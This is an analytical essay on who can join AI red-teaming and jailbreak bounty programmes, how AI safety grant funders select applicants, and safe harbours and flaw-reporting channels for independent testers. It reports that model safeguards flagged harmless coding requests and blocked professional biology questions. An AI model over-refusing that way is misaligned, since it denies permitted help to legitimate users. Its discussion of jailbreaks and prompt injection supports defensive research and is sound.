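Under these rules, an outstanding independent researcher can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access in her own name, but if she ran a security firm, the firm might qualify on the strength of one recent public credit for finding a software flaw. The difference makes more sense if the concern is accountability rather than skill, since a lone researcher can't credibly run a background check on herself. Anthropic requires organisations at this level to confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic.

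Accountability matters even more in the biology programmes. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must show that its research fits its institutional mission. The form also covers whether it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for overseeing access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and must usually cover OpenAI's costs if its breach of the rules leads to a third-party claim. A large university with a legal department can accept these terms much more easily than a small community laboratory.

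Access can also depend on location. OpenAI made its specialised biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, available to eligible organisations worldwide in September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). But its plan for academic laboratories is open only to those at universities in the United States (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). A laboratory in Nairobi would need to apply through an organisation with a business agreement.

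The safeguards sometimes hinder legitimate work by people outside these programmes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, passing the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a newer classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Biologists were affected more seriously. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August that Fable models would continue to block professional biology questions. Anthropic was still working with the United States government on an access programme for life scientists and had only just begun to enrol people.

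Some critics accept the need to restrict access but object to how companies do it. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) points out that private laboratories now decide who gets the most advanced cyber capabilities and on what conditions. It quotes Justin Beals, chief executive of Strike Graph, who supports a controlled release but says that "opacity is not a security strategy".

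This criticism now applies more to the jailbreak bounties than to Anthropic's cyber programme. Anthropic lists the certificates and records that a firm can use to qualify for Red Team Access, gives target times for decisions, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It could publish similar guidance for its jailbreak bounty. Detailed criteria could help impostors write convincing applications, but Anthropic's cyber programme addresses this risk by asking for evidence that staff can check independently, such as an entry in a public register.

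### What a gate can contain

Vetting works best when it controls access to the dangerous thing itself. If Anthropic gives a model with weaker safeguards only to approved users, an outsider has to steal an account or persuade one of those users to help. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore watch account security closely. For example, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

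Even this protection may be temporary, because other companies may release similar models. In April, Anthropic gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations that protect critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the benefit as time for them to find and fix flaws before comparable models became widely available or reached malicious users. An early test of unreleased safeguards similarly gives the developer time to make repairs, and keeping the test secret becomes less valuable once the safeguards are public.

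The argument is much weaker when the model is already public. OpenAI released GPT‑5 before inviting people to attack it. Anthropic gives its bounty testers free access to a copy that reflects the model and classifiers its customers already use. A malicious person doesn't need an invitation to attack either company's products, and rejecting her application doesn't take away her ordinary account.

Suppose that one person in 200 would find a particular jailbreak, and that 500 people are attacking the public model for their own reasons. The chance that at least one of them will find it is 92%, compared with 14% for a group of thirty invited testers of the same ability. If each invited tester were ten times as likely to find it, the group's chance would rise to 79%, but that still leaves about a one in five chance of missing a jailbreak that the attackers will probably find. Real attackers vary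 in skill and copy each other, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show why a company should be cautious about a reassuring result from a small group, such as Help Net Security's report that over 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic recognises part of this problem. Since May 2025, it has accepted reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and other public forums. So it already expects some of these methods to circulate among people who have never signed its bounty's non-disclosure agreement. If Anthropic turns the microbiology student down, she won't have signed it either. She may be breaking the ordinary terms of use if she keeps testing, but the bounty's secrecy rules don't stop her from posting her jailbreak online.

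A better argument for admitting only vetted testers, even when the model is public, is that a public offer of $50,000 would attract people who would otherwise never have tried to extract information about pathogens. Some of them might succeed and misuse what they found. This risk mainly supports checking people's identities. A company that knows a tester's legal name can enforce a contract against her and refuse to pay someone on a sanctions list. Requiring several years of red-teaming experience adds less protection against resale, since an experienced tester can also sell a jailbreak and may know more potential buyers.

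A company could also grant separately the privileges that now come together with an invitation. The most sensitive is probably access to the list of test questions, because it shows which biological information the company is most worried about. Anthropic could share that list only with vetted testers while accepting jailbreaks from any adult who proves her identity and signs the agreement. Its staff would then try each jailbreak on the secret questions. This would take more staff time, and the new testers wouldn't know exactly what they had to achieve, but the student could submit a jailbreak she has already found.

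## How grant funders choose applicants, and whether selection predicts good work

If the microbiology student asked for a year's salary to study why jailbreaks like hers work, a grant funder would have to guess what she would discover. The funder could base that guess on her plan, her past work and perhaps the opinion of someone who knows her.

Funders disagree about how to predict who will do good work. Many rely on an applicant's record, because people who have done good research will probably do more of it. Others would rather judge the plan, so that an unknown applicant with a better idea can win. Some people doubt that any single committee predicts well. They would split the money among several grantmakers who decide separately, or draw lots among the sound proposals.

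### Who may apply

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. In 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million through its request for proposals for technical AI safety research. Its request for proposals on AI governance, which covers laws, company policies and international agreements, closed in January 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Other governments, charities and AI companies also contribute money. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the rules for the first round, in 2025, and UK AISI's *Grants* describes a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund.

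Three other organisations invited proposals in 2026. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes a call from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Schmidt Sciences also provides some of the money for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which concerns risks from interactions among many AI systems. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

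| Call | Who may apply | Usual grant | A condition that narrows the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: Alignment Project | Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies worldwide; independent researchers usually need a host | £50,000 to £1 million | The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation |
| UK AISI: Challenge Fund | Researchers at academic institutions and non-profits worldwide | £50,000 to £200,000 | The research should be something that would not happen without the grant |
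| Coefficient Giving: technical safety | Academic and independent researchers, and research organisations | $50,000 to $5 million | Staff give priority to 21 listed research areas |
| Coefficient Giving: AI governance | Anyone, in any country | $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant | Staff generally prefer researchers who work with an established institution |
| Schmidt Sciences: trustworthy AI | Individuals, teams and institutions worldwide | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million | Projects last one to three years |
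| Cooperative AI Foundation | Individuals, teams and research institutions worldwide | Two tiers, for one to two years | Overheads may not exceed 10% if Schmidt Sciences pays |
| Astralis Foundation | Researchers, writers, builders and conveners | $100,000 to $2 million | The work must concern "middle powers" |

Almost anyone could apply to at least one of these, but the smaller conditions exclude more people than the second column suggests. For example, many universities charge much more for overheads than the 10% Schmidt Sciences allows, so a scientist who qualifies for its money may find that her university won't accept it.

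The Alignment Project had more of these conditions, described in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). PhD students typically have no employment contract with their university, so they could join a project but not lead it. UK AISI usually paired independent researchers with an organisation that would receive and manage the money. If a grantee moved to another university, the funding agreement ended.

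UK AISI normally paid in monthly arrears, after grantees had reported on their milestones. A host therefore needed enough cash to pay salaries before the grant arrived, and AISI staff checked the finances of every applicant's organisation. A charity with three employees might be eligible but unable to wait a month for the money.

The terms on publication and ownership were looser than those of the jailbreak bounties. Grantees own whatever they develop, while the funders get a free worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. UK AISI decides on publication limits case by case, and told applicants who expected to publish to ask their contact at the institute. This is much better for academics than Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement, but they would be wise to get an answer before signing, since UK AISI doesn't usually negotiate its grant agreement.

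### How 800 applications became 60 grants

The Alignment Project's first round is a good case to study because UK AISI published figures for each stage. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

Applicants began with a short form that allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work and linked to a profile such as a Google Scholar page. Staff passed a proposal only if they judged it relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and thought the team could carry it out.

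UK AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, one of its own experts, who spent three or four weeks helping improve the proposal. Sponsors had no vote on the full applications. A separate panel assessed them, because UK AISI worried that sponsors would argue for projects they had helped to write.

Giving shortlisted applicants a month with an expert sponsor seems sensible. A mathematician who has never worked on AI safety may have a useful idea but not know how to present it, and the expert's help could fix that. However, it also makes applicants harder to judge, since a polished application may reflect the sponsor's ability as much as the applicant's.

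However, about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage, before the panel's careful review, and were based on the short form. UK AISI planned to announce first-stage results about a week after the deadline. If staff had started reading only after the deadline, they would have had to read more than 100 forms a day.

The staff's first reading could affect the quality of the grantees more than the panel's choice. Suppose that the quality of the 800 proposals follows a normal distribution, as in the best-of-many calculation. If staff had picked the best 101 and the panel had then chosen 60 of them at random, the grantees would have averaged about 1.64 standard deviations above the typical applicant. If staff had picked 101 at random and the panel had then chosen the best 60, the average would have been only 0.65 standard deviations above. Even a panel with perfect judgment couldn't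 have added very much, because it chose more than half of the applications it saw.

About 7.5% of applicants got a grant. Other funders, including OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, are at least as selective. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and gives grants for many purposes besides AI safety, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, or 6.4%. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that he thought many of the rejected ideas were great, but he ran out of money, had conflicts of interest, or couldn't evaluate an idea deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it.

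Some funders don't tell rejected applicants which of these reasons applied to them. UK AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no feedback, and Coefficient Giving doesn't usually comment on the short first applications it receives. UK AISI allowed people to revise a proposal and submit it in a later round, which it expected to open in the summer of 2026, but by August its plans had changed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer further academic grants.

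### What a score is worth

These decisions are better when reviewers' scores closely match the quality of the work applicants would go on to do. Correlation measures this match on a scale where 0 means the scores don't predict quality at all and 1 means they rank every applicant perfectly.

Suppose a funder supports the top 10% of applicants by score, and that both scores and true quality follow a normal distribution. If scores matched quality perfectly, the average grantee would be 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. That advantage shrinks in proportion to the correlation between scores and quality, to about 1.05 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.6 and about 0.5 at 0.3. Even at 0.3, the funder does clearly better than chance, because the average grantee would be better than about 70% of applicants.

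Such a funder would also reject most of the best applicants. About 22% of those who truly belong in the top tenth would get a grant at a correlation of 0.3, and about 39% at 0.6. Missing them matters more if a few projects produce most of the benefit, as many research funders believe.

More accurate scoring raises the average quality of funded projects far more than a larger pool of applicants does. If a funder with a correlation of 0.3 attracted twice as many applicants and supported the same number of projects, the grantees' average would rise from 0.53 to 0.62. The funder would need roughly 170 times the original number of applicants to raise it to 1.05. So a grant funder who can't tell good proposals from bad ones gains much less from advertising widely than a contest organiser whose staff can test the entries.

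Staff time is already short. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, a job advertisement from late 2025, states that the technical team had three grantmakers, who had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to exceed $130 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving wanted more staff partly so that the team could investigate more of the promising proposals "instead of having to aggressively triage". MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a training placement with the team, puts the final total for 2025 above $150 million. Divided among three people, that is more than $50 million each, or over $200,000 per working day.

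The pressure continued in 2026, when Coefficient Giving described itself in a spring recruitment post as "acutely capacity-constrained" while trying to allocate about $1 billion to AI safety and the prevention of biological catastrophes. It planned to hire at least ten more grantmakers and senior generalists. If an extra grantmaker raised the correlation between scores and quality even slightly, the improvement would apply to tens of millions of dollars, so the salary seems justified.

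### Should a funder back the person or the plan?

The best argument for relying on an applicant's record is that research rarely goes according to plan. A proposal written in September may be obsolete by January, especially in a field where the models change every few months. The funder then depends on the researcher to notice this and choose a better project. Her earlier papers and the opinion of someone who has worked with her are better evidence that she can do so than 500 words about the original project.

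Coefficient Giving puts considerable weight on this argument. In the first stage of its governance call, staff mainly looked at whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, whether the applicant had a good record or showed promise, and whether she had sound strategic judgment. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for unrestricted grants, which an organisation can spend as it likes, and expected a record of successful work close to what the organisation planned to do next. This is reasonable because an unrestricted grant has no project to judge.

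One argument for judging applicants' plans instead of their publications is that publications partly reflect the support people have already had. Someone who spent five years at a rich laboratory had colleagues to write papers with and computers to run experiments on, while someone who spent them teaching school had neither, however able she was. Blind judging, as at InnoCentive, would keep funders from rewarding that earlier support.

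Judging a submission by its contents alone is harder to defend for grant proposals than for red-teaming findings, because nobody can test a research plan without doing the research. Polished writing has also become weaker evidence of an applicant's ability, because applicants can now have a language model write for them.

Most funders consider both the proposal and the applicant's record, and in principle they should. If a proposal's score and an applicant's record each correlated 0.3 with the quality of her future work, and their errors were unrelated, combining them would raise the correlation to about 0.41.

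This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, though, even if the funder isn't prejudiced. Suppose newcomers and established researchers are equally good on average, and the funder supports anyone whose expected quality is at least half a standard deviation above the mean. About 11% of the established researchers would qualify, compared with 5% of the newcomers, because the funder knows less about the newcomers and its estimate of each one therefore stays closer to the average.

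UK AISI's Alignment Project welcomed applications from people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. But when asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, UK AISI said approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. These statements may both be true, since a funder can accept applications from newcomers and still fund them less often.

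The three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate its first round suggest how it reconciled them. One comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. In another, the well-known economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict. Like InnoCentive's successful outsiders, economists with named professorships can be new to AI safety but experienced in research. These three projects may not be typical of the other 57.

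A funder can help people without a track record by giving them an easy way to build one. Coefficient Giving encouraged newcomers to have a low bar for applying to its technical call. The first step was an application of only 300 words, and for small grants it expected to decide after some further information and a short video call. In its governance call, it suggested that applicants without a research record name experienced advisers. It also has a separate programme for individuals who want to study or change careers.

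Some smaller schemes could serve the same purpose. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. The credits pay for experiments but not living costs, so the offer will mostly help people who already have an income. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants with computing and office space, but gives priority to people who will participate actively and in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hubs, so a newcomer in Lagos would have to move to get that priority.

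### Finding people before they apply

Funders can choose only from the proposals they receive. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, writing as lukeprog (2025), claimed that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Examples included policy work in neglected countries and projects to develop better specifications of how AI models should behave. Coefficient Giving therefore wanted to do more "active" grantmaking, in which staff decide what is missing and look for somebody to do it. It calls renewing grants and reading applications "passive" grantmaking.

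Coefficient Giving has since moved a good deal of effort into finding and filling gaps. When the governance call closed in January 2026, it assigned more staff to this work and hadn't decided when to invite governance proposals again. In September it launched *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for people to found new AI safety organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* gives the terms as up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more available for exceptional opportunities where the team has a strong record.

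The objection to this approach is that staff will mostly find people they or their friends already know. Suppose a grantmaker needs someone to run a project on model specifications. She asks five researchers she trusts, who have all worked in the same few organisations, and they suggest former colleagues. She picks the best of these, and next year she asks the new grantee for suggestions too. An equally good candidate in São Paulo whom none of them knows is never considered, even though nobody has acted unfairly.

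Some of Coefficient Giving's own statements support the charge and suggest that applicants who have never met anyone there are at some disadvantage. It admitted that its 21 technical research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It told governance applicants that familiarity with its general perspective on AI would probably improve their chances, and advised people it had funded before to contact their grantmaker directly.

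There are decent replies to this objection. Coefficient Giving expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff, who also disagree with each other, and it encouraged people from varied backgrounds to apply. It makes sense for reviewers to concentrate on subjects they know, because they would presumably judge other subjects less accurately. In the technical call, Coefficient Giving reported that many researchers had switched into AI safety in recent years and produced work it considered valuable. It could hardly have seen this if the same small circle had received all the money.

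Much of this dispute is about facts that funders could publish. If Coefficient Giving disclosed what share of its grants went to people with no previous connection to its staff or grantees, and how those grants turned out, outsiders could judge whether its network was too narrow. UK AISI has published the full list of Alignment Project grantees, so an outsider could check in a few days how many of them had worked on AI safety before.

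Headhunting also takes more staff time than reading applications, as lukeprog acknowledged. There are so few grantmakers that while they look for founders, nobody examines the proposals that have already arrived. That may well be the right choice if most of the important gaps attract no good proposals. But the staff then decide which gaps matter, and without an open call, outsiders lose one of the few ways they had to tell the staff about something they overlooked.

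### Several grantmakers, or a lottery

Coefficient Giving expects to "rely significantly on grantmakers' inside views", meaning each grantmaker's own understanding of the subject. A knowledgeable grantmaker can then act on a good idea before everyone else agrees with it, but whether an application is funded may depend on which of three people reads it.

The simplest remedy is to average several reviewers' scores. If one reviewer's scores correlate 0.3 with quality and each reviewer makes different mistakes, the average of six reviewers' scores would correlate about 0.61, which would double grantees' advantage in quality over the typical applicant.

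However, reviewers who share a background will share some of their mistakes. If each reviewer's scores correlate 0.3 with the truth, and half of the variation in their errors comes from something they share, such as enthusiasm for the same research agenda, then six reviewers' combined scores would correlate only 0.38 with the truth. Adding more reviewers could never raise that above about 0.41. The reviewers would still appear to agree rather well, because their scores would correlate about 0.55 with each other. A funder shouldn't treat agreement on a panel as proof of accuracy unless it has chosen people who think differently.

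Another drawback of averaging is that it favours proposals nobody objects to. Regranting tries to avoid this. A donor gives several people separate budgets, and each can make grants without the others' consent. If each of five grantmakers has a 20% chance of liking an odd but promising project, a majority vote would fund it about 6% of the time. If any of them could fund it alone, the chance would be about 67%.

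The same arithmetic applies to bad projects. If each grantmaker has a 20% chance of overlooking the danger in a plan to publish hazardous biological information, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will fund it. Regranting therefore suits projects whose worst outcome is wasted money. For research that might do serious harm, it would be safer to let any grantmaker veto a proposal.

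Some large funders already spread their decisions to a limited extent. Each member of the Alignment Project's coalition, which includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, could score applications by its own criteria, so a proposal that one funder disliked might appeal to another. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* explains that the company gave $7.5 million to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. A researcher whose project might embarrass one of those companies would presumably be glad that other members could fund it.

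Coefficient Giving offered to show governance proposals, with the applicant's permission, to more than 20 other philanthropists. This gives applicants more chances of funding, but probably fewer than the number suggests. The philanthropists mainly hear about opportunities that Coefficient Giving recommends, so they can repeat its mistakes.

In a grant lottery, the funder first removes proposals that are irrelevant, incompetent or dangerous, then draws lots among the rest. Supporters think reviewers can often tell a sound proposal from an unsound one but can't reliably tell the 10th best from the 20th, so ranking the remaining proposals wastes time and allows favouritism. Losing a lottery would also be easier to accept, since applicants would know they had been unlucky.

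Suppose a funder can fund 10 of 100 applicants. If its scores correlate 0.3 with quality, the ten highest scorers will average about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in quality, while ten drawn at random from the top 30 will average about 0.35. At a correlation of 0.6, the figures are 1.05 and 0.70. In this calculation, the lottery always lowers the grantees' average quality, but by half as much at the lower correlation. If reviewers can't rank the top 30 better than chance, the lottery doesn't lower expected quality at all.

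The objection to a lottery among the top 30 applicants is that reviewers who can identify that group probably know at least a little about the order within it. A funder with time to talk to all 30 could learn more. The lottery is more attractive to a funder who doesn't have that time and would otherwise reject people because nobody had looked at their proposals properly. A funder could also use the lottery only for close cases, for example by supporting the five clear favourites and drawing the other five from the next 15.

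### What AI safety grants show so far

Much more has been published about applications for AI safety grants than about their results. The Alignment Project's figures reflect wide interest and stiff competition, but they don't measure whether the 60 projects will be better than 60 that UK AISI could have picked at random. Most statements about success are general and come from funders themselves. For example, lukeprog wrote that Coefficient Giving's earlier active grantmaking had gone very well, and marked this as his own opinion.

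UK AISI will get some evidence from its grantees, who must submit a final report on their findings and on whether they delivered what they agreed to. But a team can deliver everything it promised and learn nothing useful, or abandon its plan after two months because it has discovered something more important. A funder that wants to know whether it chose well needs somebody to judge the value of the work, preferably without knowing how the original reviewers scored it.

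To measure its reviewers' accuracy, a funder also has to find out what happened to the applicants it turned down. If scores correlated 0.6 with quality among all applicants, the correlation would be only about 0.29 among the top 10%, whose scores are all high. A funder that compared its grantees only with each other might therefore conclude that its reviewers were poor when they were quite good.

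Many of those people will have done the research with other money, or done other work that a reviewer could assess. The comparison would still be rough, because the grant helps people do better work and because funders reject some applicants for reasons unrelated to quality. In February 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving decided to close its forecasting fund shortly after the deadline for its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It continued to evaluate the proposals but expected to support fewer than it had announced, so some good applicants probably missed out.

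A funder could deal with most of these problems by drawing lots among the close cases. The winners and losers would be alike on average, so any later difference between them would show the grant's effect. If the funder also gave a few grants to randomly chosen applicants with lower scores, it could learn whether its scores predict good work among applicants who all received funding.

Such a study would need many grants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 63 people in each, and the first round of the Alignment Project produced 60 grantees in total. One funder would need several years to collect enough cases. Several funders could do it sooner if they recorded their scores in the same way and pooled the results. The members of the Alignment Project's coalition already read many of the same applications.

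## The case for protecting testers who were not invited

A research grant doesn't give its recipient permission to attack a company's model. If the microbiology student won a year's funding to study jailbreaks in Claude, Anthropic could still close her account in the first week for breaking its terms of use. She could apply to the company's invited programme instead, but its non-disclosure agreement would probably stop her from publishing the results her funder wanted.

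Some researchers think nobody should need a developer's permission to look for faults in a product that millions of people already use. A company that picks its own testers can leave out the ones likely to embarrass it. Even if it picks them honestly, it may overlook people whose ideas about harm differ from its own. These researchers want developers to publish rules for testing and leave alone anyone who follows them. They are asking for less than an open bounty, because developers wouldn't have to pay uninvited testers or give them early access.

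### What a safe harbour would promise

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI developers to make two voluntary promises about systems they have already released. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The company would treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It would also give up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows lawsuits against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works.

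Under a technical safe harbour, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to restore any account it suspends by mistake. Testers need these promises even from a company that never sues anybody, because it can still end a research project by closing an account.

In return, testers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could study behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids. For example, someone could try to get a chatbot to produce hate speech and measure how often it complies.

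A company can't promise that the government won't prosecute. Some material, such as sexual images of children, may be illegal to produce whatever the reason. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it defined that research as the testing and correction of security flaws. It isn't clear that measuring racial bias in a chatbot's answers qualifies. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

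### Closed accounts and avoided subjects

Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the safe harbour paper, investigated whether the image generator Midjourney plagiarised existing pictures. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and they couldn't easily rejoin because the company also banned their email addresses and credit cards.

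Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether some were justified.

The research people avoid may matter more than the research companies interrupt. Researchers described choosing milder subjects, waiting to see whether others got into trouble, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, partly because they could download and test it on their own computers without risking an account. But a weakness in Llama 2 may not exist in ChatGPT, which far more people use. According to a talk about the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, some researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the company they criticise,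 which a safe harbour could do little about.

The paper draws this evidence from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. It acknowledges that this leaves out people who were too worried to do the research, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But researchers who have clashed with a company presumably have more reason to join a campaign for safe harbours, which could make the problem look larger. The legal examples are less direct than the suspensions. They include threats against ordinary security researchers, and OpenAI's attempt to have a lawsuit by the *New York Times* dismissed on the ground that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

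Even so, strict terms plausibly deter honest testers more than malicious ones. A researcher who is banned may lose an account she needs for her other work, while a criminal loses little. In the earlier example, thirty invited testers had only a 14% chance of finding a jailbreak that one person in 200 would find. If a safe harbour persuaded another 300 honest people to look, that chance would rise to 81%. Nobody knows how many people a safe harbour would attract.

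### Who decides what counts as good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for ordinary security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought removing this condition mattered most, because a company is least likely to be impartial when a finding embarrasses it.

Suppose a researcher shows that a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than it gives men. She reports the problem, waits 90 days and publishes. If the company then decides that she wanted publicity more than a fix, it can withdraw its protection after she has relied on it. Even if the company sincerely believes this, she will have taken a risk that she couldn't assess when she started.

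HackerOne takes a similar position in its guidance for companies on its platform. It says an organisation shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw a safe harbour retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should consult best practices and standards. This works better for software than for AI. Security researchers have had decades to settle when to notify a company and how much to publish, while Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers disagreed even about which kinds of red teaming were acceptable. Because AI red teaming has few established standards yet, an independent reviewer would probably be more useful to both sides.

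A legal safe harbour also differs from vetting in that the company judges a tester's conduct once she has finished, rather than who she is before she starts. The microbiology student would have the same protection as a professor if she followed the same rules. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in January 2024, when it responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The word "academic" left some doubt about whether the safe harbour covered people like the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's Arena.

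### Which reports AI companies accept

A company's promise not to sue testers is less useful if they have nowhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting policies at 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, then searched the companies' websites, the main bounty platforms and the web.

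Ninety-six companies, or 36%, had no apparent reporting channel. Another 40% offered rewards, and the rest accepted reports without paying or only gave a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among makers of AI models, 48% mentioned AI problems and only 8% had no apparent channel.

Piao and his colleagues then counted how often these policies placed particular problems in or out of scope:

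| Problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its protected details) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
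| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucinations, but its counts give 14%. The difference hardly matters with only seven mentions, since one more company accepting such reports would have doubled the number that did. The jailbreak figure is based on 11 mentions, so it is also rough at best.

A company may act on AI reports even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw. Only seven companies explicitly rejected all AI reports. Of the policies that did mention AI, 67% included some kind of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. That is more encouraging than the rest of the study, though a clause that protects someone who finds a leaking database may not cover jailbreaking a chatbot.

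Companies gave several reasons for excluding problems with a model's behaviour. Meta cited results that testers couldn't consistently reproduce, and Amazon saw no clear effect on security. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google's first point is reasonable if the worst outcome is that a user sees offensive content he asked for. It is much weaker if he asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because the answer could endanger people outside the conversation.

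Piao and colleagues compared these policies with actual harm by linking 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, misinformation 15% and privacy breaches 11%. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation therefore accounted for about 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems.

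Part of this gap arises because the database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions. Journalists are more likely to hear about a racist chatbot than about a security flaw that engineers fixed quietly. Many incidents also have no obvious fix. If someone uses a chatbot to write a false story about an election, a tester may have no flaw to report, only the chatbot's ability to write well. Piao and colleagues therefore don't insist that companies pay for these reports, but recommend that companies at least have a way to receive them and track trends.

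Their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty, which also excludes jailbreaks.

### Reporting one flaw to several companies

An outsider who finds a jailbreak that works on models from five companies has to find five reporting channels, work out whether each company accepts her finding, and fill in five forms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses this problem, and HackerOne cites it among the recommendations behind its own safe harbour for AI research. The paper uses "flaw" broadly, to include behaviour that breaks a safety policy even if nobody has attacked the system or come to harm.

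*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and proposed a common form. It found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Few forms had fields for everything engineers need, such as the model version and whether the tester used the model on a website or inside another company's product.

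The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the person reporting it gets guidance on contacting the proper authorities and can't continue, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions relevant to her case. She has to complete six fields but can fill in up to 30. She can then download the report or send it to whichever developers, public agencies and incident databases she chooses. By default, the system doesn't keep a copy.

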